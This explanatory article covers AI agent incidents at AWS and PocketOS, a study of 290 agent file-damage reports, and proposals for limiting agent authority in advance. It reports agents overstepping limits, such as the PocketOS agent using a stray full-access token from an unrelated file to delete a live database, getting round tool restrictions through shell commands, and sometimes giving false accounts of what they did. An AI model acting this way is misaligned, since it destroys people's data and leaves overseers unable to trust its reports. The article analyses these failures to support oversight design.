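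In a rebuttal published on 20 February, Amazon called the interruption brief and blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls. The only service affected was Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of Amazon's 39 geographic regions, and no customer had contacted the company about it. In CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* (2026), AWS describes the same region as one of two in mainland China, which makes the outage sound larger. The outage was minor either way, and customers' own websites and databases kept running.

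Both sides agree that an engineer was using Kiro, that Cost Explorer went down and that the engineer had more access than intended. According to GeekWire, the Financial Times's original story included Amazon's main defence. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon has neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted the environment.

They disagree about whether it mattered that the tool was an AI agent. Amazon called this a coincidence, saying the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. They also disagree about a second incident, which Amazon employees had linked to Amazon Q Developer, another of its coding tools. Amazon called the claim that this incident affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company.

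### The chain of authority at AWS

Cloud systems usually give people access through a *role*, a named set of permissions. The table traces the authority to delete the environment, from the engineer's role to the recovery. It combines the two accounts, so its entries about the agent and the missing second approval rely on the Financial Times's sources.

| Link | What was in place | What would have broken the chain |
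|---|---|---|
| Person | An engineer whose role had "broader permissions than expected" | A role with only the expected permissions |
| Agent | Kiro, with the same permissions as the engineer | Separate, narrower permissions for Kiro |
| Approval | No need for a second person's consent | A colleague who read the plan before it ran |
| Interface | A live system that accepted the deletion | A refusal or a delay for deletions of live systems |
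| Recovery | 13 hours to restore the service | Nothing at this stage, though a faster rebuild would have shortened the outage |

The engineer's role already had wider access than intended, and Kiro received all of it because AWS reportedly treated its AI tools as an extension of whoever was operating them. It's quite possible that nobody ever decided Kiro should be able to delete that environment. Kiro got that power from the combination of two decisions, one that set up the role and another that let the tool use it.

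If Amazon's explanation is right, a correctly configured role would have prevented the outage without any change to the AI. But engineers who maintain a live service sometimes need permission to delete parts of it. Even a correctly configured role would then pass that permission to the agent, so the agent would need narrower permissions of its own.

AWS says Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless the user configures it otherwise. The public accounts don't show whether the engineer approved the deletion or let Kiro work without asking. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which fits the second possibility better.

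Afterwards, AWS trained staff and made peer review mandatory for "production access", meaning access to live systems. The Stack noted that AWS did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. A colleague could approve an engineer's request to enter a live system without seeing what the agent plans to do there, and would then be much less likely to stop a plan to delete the environment. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at a healthcare technology company, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands on live systems.

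### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Much more is public about the PocketOS deletion. Most of it comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the day after. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing.

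The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a *volume* (a unit of storage) at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent sent Railway a single deletion request, and within nine seconds the live database and the backups that PocketOS could see were gone.

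Crane restored a three-month-old backup. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had any record of them. He spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database but were still being billed.

Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported a "30-hour outage". That figure seems to come from Crane's complaint that, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. By then his customers were working again from the old backup, with large gaps. The recent data was therefore missing for at least 30 hours, but the figure doesn't measure how long the service was down.

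Railway restored the data on the Sunday. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, got it restored within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper confirmed that it took 30 minutes once the two were in touch. The repair therefore began about two days late. It's hard to say why, because in his first post Crane claims that he alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes and quotes a reply from him, but then complains that Cooper had not responded publicly.

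### What rests on Crane's word

Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that an agent found a Railway token on the user's machine and used it to delete a live volume. The token had the widest access Railway offers, and the deletion took effect immediately.

The rest comes from Crane, including the routine task, the unrelated file and the token's original purpose. He relies on the agent's own explanation of why it deleted the volume. When asked afterwards, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane treats this as a written confession. Futurism cautions that his account is not fully reliable because it depends heavily on the agent's self-diagnosis.

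That caution is right, because a language model asked to explain an action will write a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what led to the action. The agent also wrote this text after the event, in reply to an angry customer's question, so it isn't a record of the decision. The rule it quoted is less damning than it looks, since it forbids destructive commands in git, the software that tracks changes to code, and doesn't mention storage volumes. When Tom's Hardware published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic that might have settled what happened.

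### Which change would have saved the database

| Link | What it allowed | What would have broken the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Someone at PocketOS left a working token in a file | Storing the token where the agent couldn't read it |
| Agent | It could search for credentials and use them | A block on using credentials from outside the task |
| Token | Access to everything in the Railway account | A token that could only manage domains |
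| Interface | Immediate deletion, with no confirmation | A delay during which PocketOS could undo the deletion |
| Backup | The deletion also removed the backups PocketOS could see | Nothing at this stage, but a recent copy elsewhere would have limited the loss |

Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway offered tokens with narrower permissions. Crane writes that Railway's tokens have no limits by operation, environment or resource, so every one is "effectively root", with complete control. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including some that cover a single project or one environment within it. He concedes that Railway's process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious.

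A narrower token might not have helped, though. Abdelwahab describes limits on where these tokens work, but the agent's mistake was the operation it performed. If PocketOS needed the token to manage domains for its live service, even a token restricted to that environment could probably have deleted the live volume. Only a limit on operations, such as allowing nothing but domain management, would have matched the purpose for which PocketOS created the token. Railway offers detailed permissions of this kind, but for outside applications that act on a user's behalf.

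The delay is the more convincing fix because it doesn't depend on anyone choosing the right token. Railway's dashboard, the website where people manage their systems, already held deleted volumes for 48 hours in case the owner changed their mind. The agent used Railway's API, the interface for other programs, which had no such delay. Railway has now added the same 48-hour delay to the API and also delays the deletion of backups. Crane noticed the loss within minutes, so he would have had ample time to undo it, although his customers would probably still have had a brief interruption.

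This puts the decision interval after the request instead of before it. It restores some human control with little effort, since nobody has to review the thousands of deletions that are fine. It works only for actions that a company can reverse, so it wouldn't help if an agent emailed the customer database to a stranger.

Similarly, PocketOS couldn't see all the backups that existed. Its founder, Crane, quoted Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. But Railway also kept separate disaster backups at another site, which Crane apparently didn't know about, and PocketOS recovered its data from those.

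### The 290 reports

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the study of agents damaging files, helps show how typical these two failures are. It covers 290 reports dating from February 2024 to March 2026, mostly from GitHub, where developers share code and report faults. Of these, 158 describe incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a possible attack and 83 describe weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. The study assigns causes to the model, the user and the *harness*, the software that runs the model's commands and is supposed to restrain it.

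| Cause | Reports | Main forms |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | 218 | Guardrails that failed (147); fixed rules that were too loose or too strict (130) |
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130); instructions not followed (56); hidden instructions from an attacker (21) |
| User | 105 | Approval without review (80); prompts that explained too little (31) |

These three causes overlap, with an average of 1.7 per report. The harness was one of the causes in three-quarters of the reports, and the user in just over a third. Even the user's share is mostly due to design, since it stems largely from approval fatigue and opaque prompts.

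In 77 reports, a restriction applied to the agent's built-in tools but not to its shell commands. An agent that couldn't open a file with its reading tool could display it with a shell command. Similarly, when the PocketOS agent's own credential didn't work, it found another that did. An employee in that position would usually ask a colleague for access. A forgotten token in an old file is therefore more dangerous on a machine with an agent than on one used only by people, even if the token's permissions are the same.

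Among the 207 incidents and demonstrated attacks, 44% involved overwriting or otherwise changing files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. Agents often have legitimate reasons to work outside the project, for instance to read a settings file, so confining them to one folder would also stop useful work.

Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases, apologised in 21% and gave a false account in 11%. The false accounts are another reason to be careful with the PocketOS confession. Of the losses whose outcome was known, 40% were at least partly permanent, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to reverse. The PocketOS loss looked permanent for two days.

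These figures don't measure how often agents cause damage, because people mostly post about disasters and nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports and Cursor for 37, but the difference may only reflect how many people use each one and where they complain. An AI agent did much of the labelling, and the researchers then checked it.

The study also covers only files on the user's own machine, so it would include the PocketOS agent's reading of the token but not the deletion at Railway. Its user category covers people who approve commands, and the study has no separate category for whoever created a token or set up a role. It therefore doesn't show how often excessive access like that at AWS and PocketOS turns an agent's mistake into a serious loss.

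### "User error" and the nearest human

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that people can blame the nearest operator for an accident, even if that operator had little control over what the system did.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, which made the accident much worse, and a newspaper headline blamed it "primarily on human error". But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, and the reading the operators relied on was misleading. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble and had kept the reactor running. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but she objects to explanations that stop with them.

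The same objection applies to Amazon's phrase "user error", which doesn't identify the user's mistake. The phrase is fair if the engineer set up the faulty role. If the role came from another team or a default setting, the engineer may not have known that they had "broader permissions than expected", and the error belongs to whoever manages access. The engineer didn't write the rule that allowed changes without a second approval. Amazon's leadership was also pressing staff to use Kiro, with a goal of 80% weekly use, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026).

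Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, accuses Amazon of defending its AI tools more energetically than its engineers. Quinn makes a living helping companies cut their AWS bills and enjoys mocking Amazon, but the accusation fits Elish's description well. Amazon sells Kiro, so a story about user error does it less commercial damage than one about a fault in the agent. But the engineer seems to have fared better than Elish's operators, since Amazon didn't publicly name anyone.

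Amazon used the phrase again in March, about a separate series of outages on its shopping site. It said that only one of them involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. This time the company added that its own systems had let the mistake spread further than it should have. It denied that AI-written code had caused any of the outages. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that the reference was deleted before the meeting to discuss it. The deletion may have been an honest correction, but anyone who read only the final version would not know that AI-assisted changes had been listed as a factor.

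Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, offers a good reply to Elish in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. He argues that an agent can't grant itself a role. Some person or organisation has to give it access, and if nobody answers for that decision, everyone can use "the AI did it" as an excuse. If an agent writes and runs a script that causes an outage, he says, the person who deployed the agent is still responsible.

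Brandwine's account also makes Amazon's claim of coincidence harder to accept. He describes agents that, when asked to upgrade a database, become fixated on deleting and recreating it, which is very close to what Kiro reportedly did. Telling such an agent that it lacks permission only makes it look for another route, but explaining why it must not delete the database works much better. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand. But a company that gives engineers wide access relies on them not to use most of it, and it can't assume the same of an agent.

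Brandwine's rule has its own weakness, because the person who deploys an agent is often the nearest human. At PocketOS, that would be whoever started the agent on its routine task. That person may not have created the token, and had no say in what Railway's tokens could do or how its API handled deletions. Making them answer for the whole loss would repeat the mistake Elish describes.

It makes more sense to hold people responsible for the access they granted, as far as they could have known how broad it was. Railway knew what its tokens could do and already delayed dashboard deletions by 48 hours, so it should answer for an API without that delay. PocketOS should answer for leaving a live credential where an agent could find it and for having no recent backup of its own elsewhere. The five minimum requirements for the industry at the end of Crane's post all apply to vendors. Cooper blamed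 a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token but acknowledged that the old interface lacked the delay.

Assigning responsibility this way requires records that name more than one person. Brandwine says every agent at Amazon now has its own identity, so a log reads "this agent did this on behalf of Eric" instead of "Eric did this". Railway's API could not make that distinction, because a request with a valid token looked the same whether it came from a person, a script or an agent. Amazon's logs are a clear improvement, but they still name only the person who used the access. If Eric's role was too broad, an investigator also needs to know who gave it to him.

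## Proposed ways to grant an agent limited authority in advance

The agents at AWS and PocketOS could delete live systems although, as far as the public accounts show, nobody had decided to let them. Several recent proposals, most of which have not been implemented, would require someone to make that decision before an agent starts work. They would also limit what the agent may do and for how long, and name a person accountable for it.

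### A set of actions approved in advance

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes authorizing some actions by security software in advance. If an intruder is copying a company's files, the software may have only seconds to cut off the affected machine, so approval would come too late. A named person, the "accountable owner", therefore defines an *action envelope* beforehand, which is a class of actions that the software may take immediately, within set bounds. The company must be able to undo these actions within a time it can tolerate, and people check a sample of them afterwards. The software needs approval for any other action, even an urgent one.

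For example, the envelope might let software block a suspicious internet address for an hour. This would annoy an innocent customer using that address, but the block would end by itself. The same software could not launch a test attack on a live system until a person approved that particular target.

Ghanem uses five criteria to decide how much freedom each kind of action allows:

- how serious a mistake would be
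- how easily someone could undo it
- whether the decision can wait for a competent reviewer
- whether something independent of the agent can check the result
- whether an attacker could influence what the agent sees

Reversibility matters most because it "converts an error into a cost". However, the detailed rule also lets software take an irreversible action if an independent check exists and there is no time for a review.

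For refunds, the rule is stricter than most shops would want. A customer can fake a photo of a broken kettle, and the shop has no independent way to check it. Read literally, the rule would therefore require a person to decide every refund, even one of five dollars. Ghanem wrote the rule for software security and lets each owner set the thresholds, so a shop could reasonably exempt small refunds.

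### Possible, permissible and authorised actions

de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, give a more formal version for banks. They work at the AI laboratory of the Spanish bank Santander, though the paper doesn't speak for the bank. Their design, *bounded decision authority*, separates what an agent can do from what it may do, using three sets of actions:

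- *D* contains every action the agent is able to perform.
- *D′* contains the actions in *D* that the organisation's rules can ever permit.
- *EDS*, the "effective decision space", contains the actions in *D′* that the agent may take now without asking anyone.

One filter removes the forbidden actions from *D* to produce *D′*. Another filter takes account of the agent's role, its current authority and the risk of the situation to produce *EDS*. For a shop's refund agent, the result might look like this:

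| Where the action falls | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| In *D* but not in *D′* | A refund to an account that did not pay for the order | The system blocks it, whoever asks |
| In *D′* but not in *EDS* | A $300 refund | It waits for an employee |
| In *EDS* | A $40 refund for a broken kettle | It goes ahead |

Each of the three sets needs different people to check it. Engineers can list what the agent's tools do, lawyers can say what the rules permit, and a manager can choose how much of that to delegate. Robodebt's averaged debts were outside *D′*, and no internal approval could have changed that, because only Parliament could have permitted them.

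The design depends on every important action passing through a point where software can refuse it. If an agent can find an over-broad token in a forgotten file, as the agent at PocketOS did, *D* includes actions missing from the company's list, and those actions bypass the filters.

### A refund agent with three limits

Suppose the shop lets its agent pay refunds of up to $50 each, at a rate of up to 200 an hour. The owner expects to stop a faulty agent within 30 minutes of its first bad refund. Even if every refund in that time is wrong and as large as the limit allows, the exposure is:

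$50 × 200 an hour × 0.5 hours = $5,000

This maximum holds only if the software spaces the refunds evenly, at one every 18 seconds. If the software just counts refunds and resets the count on the hour, a faulty agent could issue 200 refunds just before three o'clock and 200 just after, paying out $20,000 in a few minutes without breaking the hourly limit.

The table changes one number at a time, with evenly spaced refunds.

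| Change | Refunds before the stop | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | $5,000 |
| Limit of $100 a refund | 100 | $10,000 |
| 400 refunds an hour | 200 | $10,000 |
| One hour to stop | 200 | $10,000 |
| 16 hours to stop, because nobody notices until morning | 3,200 | $160,000 |
| A week to stop | 33,600 | $1,680,000 |

Doubling any of the three numbers doubles the loss. The stop time matters most in practice because it depends on somebody noticing the fault, while software enforces the other two. A shop that audits its refunds weekly doesn't have a 30-minute stop time, even if the switch works in a second.

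The shop can remove this dependence with a limit on total payouts, similar to a trading firm's capital threshold. The agent stops after paying out $5,000, and the owner checks a sample of the refunds before releasing the next $5,000. If the agent normally pays 60 refunds an hour, averaging $25 each, it will reach the limit every 3 hours and 20 minutes. Someone has to be available for these checks day and night, or refunds will stop until morning.

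All these limits apply to money wrongly paid. An agent that wrongly refuses every customer stays within every limit, and its accounts look good. The shop therefore also needs an alarm on the share of refusals and a way for customers to complain.

### Widening and renewing authority

A shop whose agent has worked well for months will want to raise the $50 limit. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues insist that no agent earns more authority automatically. A person must approve and document the increase. Approval requires evidence from stress tests or simulated attacks, a way to return to the old limit, and, for important changes, independent validation. The approval expires after a set period, and the agent then needs recertification.

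Authority can be reduced or suspended immediately after a violation or a worrying change in the overall pattern of decisions. It makes sense to treat increases differently because an unnecessary reduction mostly causes delay, while an unjustified increase can cause losses until someone notices. Ghanem likewise reserves every change to the envelope for people, and wants each widening recorded with the name of the person who made it. In Amazon's case, that record would show who gave an engineer such a broad role, which the logs leave unclear.

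An agent's good record at one limit is weak evidence that it will do well at a higher one. If staff check 3,000 randomly chosen refunds of $50 or less and find no errors, the true error rate for refunds of that size is probably below 0.1%. But a $500 limit would attract people who previously had little reason to cheat. The shop would learn more by raising the limit to $75 for a month and checking the refunds between $50 and $75.

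### A register of agents and a tested stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that an agent stores an instruction but not the purpose behind it. They cite a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations had discovered unapproved agents in use, while only a fifth had a procedure for shutting down old agents. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, and Rosenbacke and colleagues treat its figures as rough.

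Their remedy is a register with four entries for each agent: a named owner, a one-line purpose that the owner has written, no more permissions than that purpose requires, and an expiry date. The agent stops on that date unless someone renews it. They compare this to a power of attorney, which gives control to a named person in writing, within limits, and in a form that the giver can take back. An entry for the refund agent might read:

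| Entry | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of customer service, by name |
| Purpose | Refund customers for goods that arrived damaged |
| Permissions | Read orders and photos; refund the original card, up to $50 |
| Expiry | 31 March |

The purpose is useful because a reviewer can compare the permissions with it. If this agent could also change customers' addresses, even someone who knows nothing about software could see the mismatch.

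An expiry date guards against authority that was valid when granted but no longer is. Australia unlawfully cancelled benefits for 27 months after the law changed. A yearly renewal would have made someone review the arrangement at least twice in that time, but this might not have helped unless it had brought the lawyers and the policy team together. Renewal also takes time. A company with 2,000 agents and yearly expiry dates has to renew about eight every working day, and it could easily start approving them unread.

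There should also be evidence that an agent can be stopped. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask the companies that build the most capable AI systems to show that someone has used their power to stop a system or tested it under independent observation, or else to admit that neither has happened. They call an untested power "a claim, not a fact". Ghanem asks for regular drills that record how long a halt takes, and for a stop mechanism that works from outside the system, because an attacker who has compromised the AI may also have compromised its internal checks.

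If a drill shows that it takes two hours to find someone with the right password on a Saturday night, the refund agent's maximum loss is $20,000 instead of $5,000. The owner can then fix the procedure or lower the other limits.

### Business rules hidden in prompts

The limits cap how much the agent can pay, but the agent still decides whom to pay by following its instructions, which often sit in a prompt, the text that tells a language model how to behave. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) uses the term *rule debt* for the work that builds up when business rules move from managed systems into prompts and agent workflows that nobody manages. Somebody eventually has to find those rules, test them, track their versions and reconcile them with official policy. The name comes from "technical debt", programmers' term for the future repairs that a quick fix makes necessary.

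Suppose the shop's policy gives customers 30 days to report damage. A support manager adds a sentence to the agent's prompt telling it to be flexible with loyal customers. A colleague in another country gives a similar agent a 14-day deadline, following an old version of the policy. Neither rule has an owner, a version history or a test. Both take effect immediately in thousands of cases, and customers with the same complaint get different answers.

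In the older system, changing the refund deadline probably meant requesting a software update, and the approval left a record. Editing a prompt takes only seconds. The shop may therefore require a director's signature to raise the refund limit from $50 to $60 while letting anyone on the support team edit the prompt to change who qualifies. To prevent this, the shop could treat prompts as part of the grant of authority, require the same approval to change them, and record the prompt's version number with each decision.

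Hydari and Muzaffar expect rule debt to grow fastest when a company hands work to outside agents but remains responsible for the results. They present a theory but no measurements, so nobody knows how large the problem is. Managed systems also have faults. Robodebt's averaging rule was unlawful even though it was part of an official system with a budget and a project team.

### What a signed payment mandate proves

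Designs for payments are further along than the others, because shops and card companies need common rules before they can accept orders from an agent. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure sign-in. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses *mandates*, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may buy. A "checkout mandate" covering the goods goes to the merchant, and a "payment mandate" covering the money goes to the companies that handle the payment.

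If the user is present, they review and approve the final basket and price. If they want the agent to buy something later, they instead approve an "open" mandate, which sets conditions for the purchase. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it uses its own key to sign a "closed" mandate for that one purchase, then sends both mandates together. The approval screen must run on ordinary software, not a language model, because a model might misstate what the user is approving.

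In a sample purchase in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the open mandates allow an agent to buy one pair of limited-edition gold trainers in women's size 9 from a named shop for no more than $200. The mandates expire after an hour. The agent finds the shoes for $199. Other conditions can set a total budget, allow repeat purchases or restrict the payment date.

The merchant checks the signatures, uses a digital fingerprint to confirm that the mandate refers to the basket it is about to sell, and checks that the shoes and the shop meet the user's conditions. The payment companies check the $200 limit. Ordinary code must carry out all these checks. The documentation assumes that nobody can prevent *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. A deceived agent may still choose badly, but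 only within the conditions the user set.

This is a fairly strong form of validated authority because the merchant can confirm that a grant exists, hasn't expired and covers the purchase. Railway's system could check only that the token worked.

However, the documentation's claim to provide "non-repudiable proof of intent" (proof that the user can't later deny) is too strong. The shopping agent writes the mandate after working out what the user wants, and that step is outside AP2's scope. If the user asked for gold trainers for her brother and the agent put women's size 9 in the mandate, every signature will still be valid and every check will pass. The user could have noticed the mistake on the approval screen, but people approve permission prompts without reading them, and they probably won't take more care with a familiar shopping app.

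Some wishes are also hard to turn into conditions. One example in the documentation is a request for two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. Software can check the price, but the agent has to translate "near the main stage" into a list of acceptable tickets.

In one version of the design, the company that provides the agent signs on the user's behalf, so the merchant learns only that this company vouches for the user's approval. AP2 forbids an agent to reuse a mandate for a second purchase unless the first was rejected. Payment companies may refuse overlapping purchases, but the protocol doesn't require them to, and a merchant can't see what the agent has bought elsewhere.

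In a dispute, the mandates and receipts show what each party saw, which would quickly clear the shop that sold the size 9 shoes. They would not settle whether the user or the agent's developer should bear the loss. AP2 leaves the rules on liability to the payment networks.

### Documented and practised authority

Every design described so far relies on a document that states who may decide what, but in many organisations that document is wrong. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) proposes measuring the gap between documented and practised authority before a company gives an agent permissions based on the document.

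Shariff describes each authority with six elements: who may act, what they may do, to what, within which area, on what basis, and how far practice departs from the other five. The last is a score called the "DNA-Coefficient", because Shariff thinks of each organisation's real pattern of influence as its DNA. A score of zero means that practice matches the documents. A separate flag shows the direction of any gap.

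In Shariff's example, a company's policy requires a regional director to approve discounts above 10%. A new director recently took over, but sales staff still ask the previous one, whom they trust. The pricing system also still lists the previous director, so it would block the new one. An agent that relies on the system's permissions would treat the wrong person as the approver.

Shariff would estimate the gap by three methods:

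- comparing the recorded approver of past decisions with the person who actually decided, according to emails and notes
- mapping who communicates with whom, to find people with more influence than their job title suggests
- asking staff whom they would consult

If the previous director had actually decided 20 of 50 sampled discounts, comparing the records would show a gap of 40%. Before anyone uses the final score, a business manager, an engineer and someone from compliance or audit must each confirm a different part of it. An agent could then check the score before acting and refer the decision to a person if the gap is large.

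The idea resembles Aghion and Tirole's suggestion of counting how often bosses overrule subordinates, since both are meant to measure real authority. For companies with agents, Shariff adds the useful question of who writes the agent's goals and sets its permissions. That person may now control more decisions than the director.

Nobody has tested the score, although Shariff plans a pilot. The paper doesn't specify how to weight the three methods, so two analysts could get different results from the same evidence. Shariff acknowledges that mapping people's messages also raises serious privacy problems. A gap doesn't show whether the sales staff are ignoring a sensible policy or the policy is out of date.

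A score of zero can be misleading too. Robodebt's staff followed their department's procedure, so documented and practised authority could have matched closely even though the law allowed neither. The score is best used to check whether the documents match the organisation's practice, and a lawyer still has to check whether the organisation was entitled to decide.

### Reversible for whom, and for how long

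The case for letting an agent act first depends on being able to undo its actions, which is hard to judge. A shop can easily reverse a refund in its accounts, but it may never recover the money if a fraudster has already spent it. Conversely, the deletion of PocketOS's data seemed permanent until Railway restored it.

An action may also be reversible only for a limited time. Railway delays deletions by 48 hours, which is too short for a customer who checks only once a week. A company should therefore count an action as reversible only if the time available to undo it is comfortably longer than the time it usually takes to discover a mistake. Similarly, Ghanem allows software to disconnect live servers on its own only if the company has tested that it can restore them automatically.

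A larger problem is that Ghanem's definition refers to the time that the organisation can tolerate. The Australian government eventually repaid people who had paid debts they did not owe, which reversed the error in its accounts but not the harm to anyone who had missed rent payments in the meantime. When an agent's decisions affect outsiders, the envelope should use the time that those outsiders can tolerate, which may be a few days for a benefit payment and several weeks for a kettle.

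### Permitted actions that add up to harm

Each refund of $50 may be acceptable, but the refund agent's limits allow $10,000 an hour, or $87.6 million a year. A customer can also split a false claim for $200 into four claims for $50. The shop therefore needs to limit total refunds as well as single ones, for instance per customer, per product and per month, though these limits will catch only the patterns the shop anticipated.

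de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues simulate a subtler version with 200 automated credit assessors. The applicants belong to two groups that are equally creditworthy, but one group has short credit histories, so estimates about its members are less certain. Each assessor makes a deduction for uncertainty:

score = estimate − λ × uncertainty

λ (lambda) measures the assessor's caution and starts at about 0.3. Uncertainty is 0.30 for people with long histories and 0.65 for people with short ones, so the deductions are 0.09 and 0.195. Every assessor treats applicants with the same score alike and therefore passes its own fairness check. But as all the assessors become more cautious, the gap between the groups' approval rates grows from 5 percentage points to 41, without a single failed check.

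A monitor that tracked the gap across all 200 assessors, and reduced some assessors' authority whenever the gap exceeded 5 points, kept it at 5.2. The simulation proves that this kind of harm is possible, but not that it is common. Its settings made the assessors steadily more cautious, so the gap was bound to grow. The monitor could also measure the true gap immediately, while a real bank would have delayed figures and often wouldn't know which group an applicant belonged to.

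### The price of waiting

Limits make some people wait for decisions that an unrestricted agent could have made correctly at once. Suppose the shop gets 4,800 refund requests a day and 5% are for more than $50. Those 240 requests need three employees if each can properly check 80 a day. If the shop lowers the limit to $25 and 30% of requests exceed it, it needs 18 employees to check 1,440 requests. The shop will then be tempted to let three people sign for all of them, which would recreate Cigna's problem.

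The hourly limit also causes delays. If a product recall brings in 3,000 requests at once, an agent that can pay 200 requests an hour needs 15 hours to deal with them, even if all of them are valid. The owner could raise the limit for a day, but would be deciding under pressure, when false claims are easiest to hide.

Waiting for approval is usually less harmful than issuing a wrong refund, but it may not be less harmful than acting wrongly when a machine is leaking files. Under Ghanem's rule, an agent can't take urgent actions outside its envelope of pre-authorized actions, which means accepting some damage that software could have prevented. When reviewers have too much work, Ghanem proposes widening the envelope openly, with a named person accountable, instead of letting reviewers skim.

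### Which designs are in use

Companies have used preset limits for years in trading, where the law requires them. Signed mandates are at an earlier stage. The August 2026 version of the Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard for connecting agents with shops, includes AP2's mandates as an optional extension that works only if both the shop and the agent's platform support it. EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for chip cards, has published a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for feedback. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the framework would let the companies involved in a payment see what the consumer had authorised.

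Agents are already making purchases, though these standards are not yet settled. Birch (2026) notes in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* that Visa announced live purchases by agents in July, and that purchases through Meta's shopping agent, Muse, averaged more than $200. Neither the announcement nor the average shows how many purchases used a signed mandate, or how often an agent bought the wrong thing.

Much less evidence supports the other designs. Ghanem reports no experiment. de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues simulated the monitoring of many agents, but not their proposed rules for widening and renewing an agent's authority, and they don't claim that Santander uses the system. Companies can set up a register on their own, but Rosenbacke and colleagues offer no evidence on whether it prevents accidents.

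In Yan's experiment, the closest one with people, participants who wrote rules in advance mostly chose to be asked again later, which is discouraging. But their rules covered only four broad categories, without limits on amounts. A manager who sets a $50 limit has an easier task, because software can enforce that limit without asking again.

Ghanem proposes a test of the central idea. At high volumes, people who check a sample of a well-limited agent's actions should catch more errors than people who approve every action. If approval catches just as many errors when the workload rises, the prediction is wrong. Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, which gives some reason to expect that Ghanem is right, but nobody has compared the two arrangements directly.
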